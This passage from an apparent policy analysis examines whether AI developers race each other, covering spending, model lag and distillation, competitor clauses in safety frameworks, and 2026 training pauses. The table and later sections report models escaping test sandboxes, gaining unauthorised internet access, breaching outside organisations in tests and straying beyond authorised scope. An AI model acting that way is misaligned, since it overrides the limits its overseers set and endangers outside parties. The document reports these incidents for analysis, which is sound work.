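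Construction time makes spending even harder to interpret than releases. If a data centre took 18 months to build, one ordered the day after Kimi K3's release would open in January 2028. If models continued to last about seven weeks at the top of the index, the leader would have changed about eleven times by then. A sensible company would therefore base its order on where it expected its rivals and its own customers to be in 2028, rather than on a single model.

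If companies plan this way, as McNamara's nuclear planners did, their spending could be highly reactive even if no order followed a particular move by a rival. Comparing past budgets would miss much of the reaction, as it can for states. A more useful study would look at a company that had to cancel a large project for a reason of its own, such as losing a power supply, and check whether its competitors changed their orders over the following year.

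Because chips are ordered well in advance, a developer that slows down in 2026 cannot make its rivals cancel the chips that will arrive in 2027. Rivals that match its restraint will probably start by using their chips differently, for example to serve more customers or do more safety research. Total spending could therefore keep rising for a year or two after development slows.

### AI that helps to build AI

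Developers now publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

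If these figures translate into faster research, companies have an internal driver that grows as their models improve. But the companies measure themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A share of code also doesn't measure speed. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and wait for experiments to finish. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's agents still needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

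Independent evidence is limited. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

Epoch's public index does not yet show a clear acceleration in 2026. On 13 August, its highest score was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had set in June, while the trend line had reached 164.5. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Epoch scored it at 167, compared with about 165 on the trend line for that date. However, a research speed-up that began in the summer would take months to reach released models. AI assistance may also be making up for other things that have become harder, which could keep the trend line straight even as the reasons for it change.

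An internal accelerator would raise speed much more in Richardson's reactive world than in his self-driven one. Suppose AI assistance makes it easier to go fast and lowers the drag, a, from 1 to 0.9 at both developers. In the self-driven world, each developer's speed rises from 5 to 5/0.9, or about 5.6. In the reactive world, it doubles from 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 to 1/(0.9 − 0.8) = 10, because each developer's gain also pushes the other to go faster. That surge would come from both the change inside the companies and their reactions to each other.

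### How far the followers trail

Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from an American developer. Over the same period, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are closer to the leaders. Epoch AI puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, fits this figure. GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed K3's score in March, a little over four months before K3 appeared.

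Developers outside China that trail the frontier report similar gaps. David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. Epoch AI's review of 2025 reported that even open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

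This is partly because followers copy the leaders, a practice ChinaTalk calls "drafting". Once a method is public, followers can skip most of the failed experiments that led to it.

Open weights let other developers start from a finished model. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows free reuse, along with six smaller models trained to imitate it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that this put capable reasoning models beyond any single American company's control and so reduced any time an American developer could gain by withholding its own. Moonshot released K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model. Developers cannot recall weights that others have downloaded, so these models would remain available during a later pause.

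Followers can also train on a leader's answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract about 16 million exchanges from Claude. It said about 3.4 million of these came from Moonshot and concerned reasoning, programming and the use of software tools, the areas where K3 later had its best reported results. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3. No court or regulator has ruled on the claims, which Taboga describes as contested.

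He also explains why imitation may fall short. A model that learns from a leader's successful answers sees few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a 1 percent chance of departing from the leader's path at each step, it will do so at least once in about 10 percent of ten-step tasks and 63 percent of hundred-step tasks. Leading developers also hide much of their models' reasoning, which is the most valuable material to copy. A follower could therefore approach a leader's test scores while remaining further behind on long tasks, so the true lag may be longer than the measured one.

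### What happens to followers when a leader slows

If a leader slows down, a follower that relies on drafting will slow down too, by an amount that depends on how much it copies. The following model is an invention for illustration. A follower gains 6 points a year from its own research, plus 1 point a year for every point by which it trails the leader:

follower's speed = 6 + 1 × gap

If the leader advances by 14 points a year, the gap settles at 8 points, because the follower then also gains 14 points a year, 6 from its own research and 8 from copying. The leader's pace and the gap match the trend and the average open-weight gap in Epoch's data, but the split between research and copying is a guess. Now suppose the leader suddenly halves its speed or stops.

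| Leader's new speed | Follower's speed after 6 months | Follower's speed after 12 months | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points a year | 11.2 | 9.6 | Shrinks from 8 points to 3.6 after a year, and eventually to 1 |
| 0 (full stop) | 8.5 | 6.0 | Closes after about ten months |

When the leader halves its speed, the follower eventually does too, even without deciding to match it. But this happens slowly. If the leader paused for six weeks, the follower's speed would fall only from 14 to about 12.5 points a year by the end of the pause.

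When the leader stops completely, the follower catches up and then continues at 6 points a year through its own research. This minimum rate would be higher for a follower with more chips or better researchers, and it could rise during a pause if the follower decided to do more original work. A follower whose own research produced more than 7 points a year would overtake a leader that had slowed to 7.

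The calculation treats the leader as a single company, but followers can copy from whichever developer is ahead. If Anthropic slowed down while OpenAI and Google did not, Chinese developers would have almost as much to copy as before. They would also have a stock of published methods, downloaded weights and saved model answers that they had not yet fully used. Restraint by one of several leaders would therefore affect followers much less than a common rule for all of them.

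The effect on followers also depends on what the leader holds back. If the leader kept developing new models but did not release them, followers could no longer query the latest ones, and their progress might slow even though the leader's had not. If the leader stopped developing models but kept selling its best one, followers could continue to learn from it.

Followers may also have reasons to speed up deliberately when a leader slows down. Bellamy argues that in an industry-wide freeze, "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market". A company that thinks this way has little desire to match a leader's pause and might see it as a chance to catch up. Losing material to copy would slow the company down, but its ambitions would speed it up, so the net effect could go either way.

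Followers also watch rivals other than the leader. When Moonshot announced K3, other Chinese AI developers had the largest losses among the companies Taboga examined. Shares in Zhipu AI fell 35 percent and MiniMax's fell 17 percent, while futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic fell only 5 and 2 percent. He cautions that other news affected prices on the same days, including a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, so the figures do not isolate the effect of K3. Still, they suggest that investors saw K3 mainly as a threat to companies with similar products. Those companies would keep competing with each other even if the American leaders slowed down.

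A shortage of compute can hold a follower back regardless of what anyone else does. Within days of releasing K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it could not serve all the demand. A developer in that position might slow its research because it needs the chips for customers.

If followers slowed down after a leader paused, their spending might show why. A follower that had chosen restraint would cut the compute it used for new models, or at least stop increasing it. One that slowed only because it had less to copy would keep spending as much as before, or more, but make less progress for the money.

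## What developers say in public, in policies and in internal documents

Releases and budgets don't show why developers acted as they did, but developers have given reasons in emails, policies, interviews and open letters. These explanations can be self-serving. Blaming rivals gives a company an excuse for going fast, and talking about its mission can hide how much it wants to win.

### Which documents to trust

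Private messages written at the time are the most reliable, because their authors did not expect outsiders to read them. But the sender usually wants something from the recipient, and when messages become public through a dispute, each side publishes the ones that help it.

In an internal memo, a manager may exaggerate a threat to make staff work harder, so a passing remark can be better evidence than a call to action. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces, from court records, a May 2023 email from Elon Musk about unpaid bills at Twitter. He called purchases of AI chips necessary, said xAI should pay for them, and added that Twitter needed machine learning for its recommendations and search. The email is a small piece of evidence for an internal driver, because Musk did not mention a competitor and had little reason to hide one when writing about bills.

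Companies write their safety policies for the public, but they also state in them what they will do under certain conditions, which outsiders can later check. The policies bind companies only loosely. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision.

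Public statements are less reliable than policies because they usually don't commit the speaker to anything. Recollections are the weakest evidence of motive, since people reinterpret their reasons once they know how things turned out. Joseph Rotblat published his account of why his colleagues stayed on the atomic bomb project forty years later, so it has this weakness.

Whatever the type of document, an admission that embarrasses its author deserves extra weight.

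### The founding of OpenAI

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. They founded OpenAI about six months later.

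Altman was clearly reacting to a rival, Google, though to what he expected it to achieve rather than to any particular move. He also assumed that others would build AI whatever he did. In Richardson's terms, he took their k to be zero, which would mean that holding back achieved nothing. The email contains no evidence for this assumption, which developers still make when they say they cannot slow down alone.

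Altman may have emphasised Google to Musk partly because he knew Musk was afraid of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Musk wrote in 2016 that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, according to Tom's Hardware.

Later messages show more specific reactions:

| Date | What prompted the reaction | What OpenAI's founders considered changing |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | The prospect that Google would build advanced AI first | Whether to start a new laboratory |
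| Before the launch in 2015 | Spending on AI by Google and Facebook | The amount of funding they would announce |
| December 2015 | Job offers they expected DeepMind to make to their recruits | Pay |
| September 2017 | Fear that DeepMind's head could end up controlling AGI | Who would control OpenAI |

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce a commitment of $1 billion, to avoid sounding hopeless next to Google and Facebook, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI later said that as a non-profit it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The comparison with rivals therefore raised the announced figure tenfold, but had much less effect on the amount OpenAI received.

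In December, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day. He asked whether Musk objected to raising everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, in an email quoted by The Verge Today (2024). Like McNamara's planners, he was again responding to a move his rival had not yet made.

These messages are about the people, money and control that a new laboratory needed before it could compete. None shows OpenAI bringing forward a training run or cutting a test short because of Google, so they are poor evidence that OpenAI adjusted its research from month to month in response to DeepMind. The rivalry probably affected OpenAI's pace more slowly and for longer. As with Buzan's weapons laboratories, it may have created an organisation that then had its own reasons to continue. If Google had closed DeepMind in 2020, OpenAI would still have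 had its staff, investors and plans.

Altman's reaction to Google also added a competitor, OpenAI. In Gan's baseline model, each new developer makes all the others devote more of their compute to research. OpenAI's founding may therefore have sped up the field more than any of its later responses to particular releases.

The September 2017 email shows that several motives can be present at once. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote it for himself and Brockman during negotiations over who would control a new company. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship", and concluded that it would be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions. Then they asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They had worked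 with him since OpenAI began and still could not tell, so people who have only his public statements are unlikely to do better.

### Missions and deadlines

In June 2015, Altman described OpenAI's proposed mission to Musk as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment". Of these two aims, only being first depends on having competitors, and companies tend to leave it out in public. xAI says its mission is to understand the universe, and Meta says it wants to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. A company with only these aims would have a fixed target and little reason to hurry when a rival released a better model. But companies write mission statements for customers, recruits and regulators, so not mentioning rivals in them is weak evidence that rivals don't affect what companies do.

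Research goals with dates are more useful. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both goals are defined by what a system can do rather than by a lead over competitors, but OpenAI could still have chosen the 2028 date by guessing when a competitor would get there.

Outsiders can, however, watch whether a developer keeps to a published date. If OpenAI kept to March 2028 after its closest rivals had slowed for a year, that would support the internal-driver account. If it moved the date back because they had slowed, that would support the action-reaction account. If it brought the date forward after a rival's breakthrough, that would fit either account.

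Deadlines can also keep a company moving despite its own experts' doubts. On the day OpenAI announced its research intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported both statements.

A mission can even be the reason a company reacts to its rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. A company that believes this, and considers itself more responsible than its competitors, has to keep up with them to carry out its mission. Its k is therefore positive even though its motive is internal.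 The argument would be just as useful to a company that simply wanted to win, so the wording alone isn't enough to tell whether a company is driven by its mission or by a desire to win.

### Clauses about competitors in safety policies

Safety policies that mention competitors are the closest thing to a public statement of how a developer would respond to its rivals. The clauses about competitors mostly concern safeguards rather than speed, but a company that requires fewer safeguards before a release can usually release sooner.

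By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published policies of this kind. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of them explicitly or implicitly judged their own models' risk against what competitors had released. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to:

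- confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed,
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly,
- assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and
- keep its own safeguards more protective.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, but its conditions prevent some of the worst outcomes. If two companies follow this rule and start with strong safeguards, neither can weaken them first, because each may act only after the other has. If a third company triggers the clause, both can lower their safeguards almost to its level, and they can do so again if it becomes more reckless, so the least careful developer would set the minimum for everyone.

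The clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival's are weaker, but does not require it to strengthen them if a rival's are stronger.

### Whether lowering safeguards adds risk

The justification for such clauses is that strict safeguards achieve little if a similar model is available without them. Williams and colleagues find this intuitively reasonable but doubt that companies could apply this reasoning reliably. A company would have to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not add much risk.

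Developers are sometimes unsure what their own models can do, so a rival's capabilities are hard to establish. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in 2025 before it had determined whether the model needed them. Rivals also keep some safeguards confidential, so they may look less careful than they are. A company might then relax its own safeguards because it wrongly believes a rival's are weak, just as the Soviet Union may have expanded its biological weapons programme in response to an American one that had already ended.

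The size of the added risk depends on the type of harm. Suppose one company has 10 million users and weak safeguards, and another has 90 million users and strong ones. If the second company lowers its safeguards to match, the number of people exposed to accidental harm, such as dangerous medical advice, rises from 10 million to 100 million. Deliberate misuse could increase much less, because a determined attacker could already have used the first company's model.

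Williams and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can accumulate. If every release raises the total risk by 5 percent and each company considers that acceptable, the risk is 63 percent higher after ten releases. They point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures by arguing that a competitor had caused more deaths.

They suggest that companies may also fear a competitive disadvantage, although no policy gives this as a reason. The same clause could therefore come from a sincere judgment about risk or from a wish to keep up.

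### Anthropic's change in February 2026

Anthropic's policy changed the most. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to allow for lowering its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

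The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the latter alone. The new version also contains commitments that depend on rivals:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
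|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
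| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind and cannot show that its models are safe | No commitment to delay |

The last row is not in the policy's list, but it follows from what the other rows leave out. It describes the situation people usually mean when they talk about a race.

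Under the 2024 version, Anthropic had to hold back unless it found that a rival was being careless. The 2026 version commits it to delay on rivals' account only if it has evidence that they are far behind or careful, so uncertainty about rivals now favours continuing instead of restraint. This matters because Anthropic says that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell which situation applies. Under OpenAI's clause, uncertainty still favours restraint, because OpenAI has to confirm that the risks have changed before it relaxes anything.

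Anthropic's commitment for when it is in the lead closely resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leading team becomes more careful as its lead grows. It also resembles the pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which the leader slows down until its rival catches up, and both firms then move only as fast as safety allows. But once competitors have caught up, Anthropic promises to keep delaying only if they can show that their models are safe.

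The policy also suggests that a rival's pause could lead Anthropic to slow down. If OpenAI stopped for a year and nobody else was close, Anthropic might gain a significant lead, which would commit it to delaying until it could show that its own model was safe. But if Google or xAI was also close, Anthropic would have no such lead and OpenAI's pause would not trigger this commitment. Gan's model similarly predicts more matching with two developers than with three or more.

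None of this applies until a model is "highly capable". Anthropic says a model meets that standard if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is probably the cause. If effective scale normally grew ninefold in a year, a doubled pace would mean 81-fold growth. In July 2026, the company clarified that a constant overall pace would not count as a doubling, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

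### Why Anthropic changed it

In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests had not shown clearly when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, so the company could not make a strong public case for collective action. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company could hardly meet the requirements for the most capable models alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that nobody can yet meet the highest security standard for model weights, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

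These reasons are still connected to rivalry, though less obviously than the remark by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead", which PC Gamer quotes from an interview with TIME. A company without competitors could respond to an impossible security standard by waiting until it became possible to meet, since waiting is a disadvantage mainly because others may continue.

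Anthropic also wrote in the policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while careless ones went ahead, had "not yet arisen". It therefore gave up a commitment because of what it expected rivals to do, rather than in response to a particular action by one of them.

Max Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he argued that AI companies had stalled regulation for years and that it was "their fault that we have the race condition in the first place". In his view, the competitive pressure is real, but the companies helped create it by not pushing to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

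After readers raised questions, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause in any circumstances it considered appropriate. In the July version of the policy, the company adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in cases the policy does not cover. The decision would still depend on its leaders' judgment at the time.

### Google, Meta and xAI

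Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safety measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still says that some measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

Google's policy takes more account of rivals for some dangers than for others. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. For models that could automate AI research, the policy lists the effectiveness of Google's safeguards and the model's own tendencies, and does not mention rivals' safeguards against harmful behaviour. For both dangers, Google may accept its protection against theft as adequate if it matches what others use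 for similar models.

Meta seems to have made its thresholds less dependent on rivals. In 2025, it asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that did no more than a competitor's might not have met the threshold. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses the test of whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one, which it could do even if other models would too. Meta still compares its models with outside ones to anticipate their risks.

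xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) does not mention competitors in its criteria for accepting a risk. xAI says it will proceed only if the risks are acceptable, given their probability, their scale and its safeguards. As written, this is the self-driven rule, with k at zero. But xAI decides what is acceptable, so competitive pressure could affect that judgment without appearing in the policy.

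The history of these documents also offers some evidence on whether developers match each other. Anthropic says its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within a few months. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but the order of events fits it. There were other influences too. Google's framework refers to British government guidance and METR's work as well as to Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first policies in February 2025, which looks more like a response to a shared deadline than to one company.

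If developers copy each other's policies, they can copy the looser parts too. Anthropic widened its exception for careless rivals in October 2024, Google DeepMind made its measures depend on what other developers do in February 2025, and OpenAI added its own clause about rivals that April. The sequence does not prove copying, since all three faced similar pressures.

### Promises to slow down if others do

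In January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos that neither could slow the pace alone. Semafor noted similar remarks from both men when it reported Anthropic's new policy the following month. By the summer, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging the American government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

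The letter shows that support for conditional restraint extends well beyond a few executives, but not how common that view is, because a petition counts only those who sign. The letter is also not entirely independent of management, since Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

It also doesn't show what the signatories believe about rivals. Slowing down hurts a developer much more if the others continue than if they soon follow. In the example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader would slow down if it saw even a one in five chance of its rival joining in. People who say that no company can go first may think rivals are less likely than that to follow, or that losing the lead would be far worse than it is in the example. They may also not have considered whether rivals would follow at all. A survey could separate these beliefs by asking staff how likely each rival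 would be to slow down within, say, three months of a verified pause at their own company.

Support for a collective slowdown does not show that a company would match a rival's unilateral restraint. A company that sees itself in a prisoner's dilemma could want a common rule and still keep racing if a rival slowed down voluntarily. The pledges made after Amodei's September essay also leave open whether companies would match such restraint.

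A company's response to proposed rules is a better guide than its public statements to whether it wants rules. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, said in September that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. A company might oppose a badly written bill and still want a good one. But outside audits would make it easier for rivals to verify each other's restraint, so a company that says it would slow down if others did has a particular reason to support them.

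Some current and former employees doubt that their companies' position is consistent. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he believes Anthropic is trying its best. Both spoke against Anthropic's commercial interest, which makes their statements more credible evidence of what they believe. In the models, however, only the beliefs of the people who set the company's pace matter.

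Governments may also hold beliefs about rivals. In the same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". He may be right about what China would choose, but an American pause would also leave Chinese developers with less to copy.

How much a company loses by acting alone may also be less certain than these statements suggest. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut its use of Claude. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, although it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. This fits the companies' argument that rivals will step in if one company holds back. But within days, Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts. The dispute was about how customers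 may use a model, not how fast a company develops one, and an app's popularity will not make up for a lost military contract. Still, some customers seem to reward a company for refusing, which developers rarely mention when they describe competitive pressure.

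## Cases in which an AI developer held back

Several developers have withheld a model or paused training. Their rivals' subsequent actions are the most direct evidence on whether restraint spreads, although a developer that pauses after a rival does may have done so for other reasons.

A second developer matches the first one's restraint only if it slows down the same activity. If one company pauses a training run and another invites in outside evaluators, the second has done something useful but has not matched the pause. The second developer must also act after learning of the first one's restraint, and because of it. That causal link is doubtful if the second developer has just had an incident of its own, or if the same shock has alarmed the whole industry.

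### Before 2026

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce spam and fake news. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had built what he believed was an equivalent and planned to release it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI, as he explained in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019). Two months later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own copy of the full model.

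Leahy's decision passes the test, since he withheld the same kind of model, knew what OpenAI had done and had suffered no incident. But it made little difference, because anyone who wanted such a model could soon download the other copy.

Google had capable chatbots well before ChatGPT. It described Meena in January 2020 and LaMDA in May 2021, but did not open either to the general public, partly because of concerns about bias and false answers. OpenAI did not follow Google's example, and released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had held back for almost three years, but it gave up that caution less than ten weeks after OpenAI's launch, announcing its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023.

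Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it began to offer Claude once the gap between the model and what was already public had narrowed. Rivals could not have matched this restraint at the time, because Anthropic had not announced it. Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times in February 2023 that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out partly because some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first. So a company that holds back in secret may not calm its competitors, who may still expect it to launch at any moment.

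### Pauses and delays in 2026

The table shows the main cases of 2026. The four weeks in the last column start when the public learned of the restraint.

| What the developer held back | Stated reason | How long it lasted | What rivals did in the next four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected users (announced in April) | Danger of misuse in cyberattacks | February to June | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and xAI released a test version of Grok 4.3 |
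| OpenAI paused some training of its newest models (18 August) | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment | Two weeks for some training, and until 28 August for the largest planned run | Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own and released Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Anthropic paused its riskier training environments (31 August) | To improve alignment and security, after incidents in its own tests | Several weeks | OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash |
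| Meta delayed a Muse model (15 September) | Safety and security concerns | Unknown | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI paused training after an incident |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models (25 September) | A model had gained unauthorised internet access | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic admitted outside evaluators |
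| OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Unknown | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, at first with restricted access |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model (26 October) | To protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January | OpenAI signed agreements with outside evaluators |

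The timing of these cases is weak evidence that developers were matching their rivals' restraint. From 31 August on, every case in the table came to light within four weeks of a rival's, but with so many cases in ten weeks, almost any pause would have closely followed another. The reasons for each pause and its details are better evidence.

Anthropic's limits on Mythos did not stop rivals from releasing new models, but one rival may have responded later with a similar restriction. In September, OpenAI restricted the most powerful cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, according to Axios. However, OpenAI had concluded that Astra crossed the highest threshold for cyber risk in its own safety policy, so it would have had reason to restrict the model even if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone.

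OpenAI's August pause is a poor example of a developer matching a rival's restraint, because it had a cause inside the company. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test models, and that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety. Staffing records in OpenAI's later *Research acceleration* report (2026) support this explanation. The time researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, and it grew significantly faster after the company responded to the Hugging Face incident in July.

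Anthropic disclosed its own training pause 13 days after OpenAI did, and both companies held back the same kind of training, reinforcement learning. But Anthropic had revealed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests, which gave it a reason to pause independent of OpenAI's restraint. If its pause had already lasted several weeks by 31 August, it began before OpenAI's announcement.

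OpenAI's incident may still have influenced Anthropic. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. A developer that follows this advice responds to a rival's accident, much as the drug companies Krieger studied dropped projects after a similar drug failed elsewhere. The accident would be just as much a reason to slow down if the rival itself had not slowed down.

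ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned the Muse delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a common slowdown. He presented the delay as something a company does for its own reasons, which fits the view that restraint has internal drivers. OpenAI likewise shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters. Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model two days later, but it had probably planned the restriction before then.

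### A pause that ended before rivals knew

OpenAI's September pause also followed an incident of its own. During the pause, the company tightened security, cut its training environments off from the internet and had teams of AI agents look for ways out, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired. Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

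OpenAI published that statement on 23 October. A rival that stopped training when it heard of the pause on 25 September, and restarted when it heard that the pause was over, would have stopped for 28 days, and OpenAI would have been training again for the last 22. The rival might have heard earlier through gossip or departing staff, but it could not count on that. The 22-day delay in learning of the restart is a real example of the detection lag in Fudenberg and Koh's models, and it was twice as long as the pause itself.

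Outsiders also had trouble checking the repairs. The Straits Times reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched every one that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining is the most plausible case of a developer slowing down because another had. The decision came after OpenAI's pauses. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei called the delay proactive and said neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it.

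The details fit less well with the idea that Anthropic was matching OpenAI. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, and had resumed weeks before Anthropic's original start date in November. If Anthropic had been matching OpenAI, it would have had no reason to wait until January. Amodei instead cited the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic first disclosed the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, where it mentioned only protection against theft.

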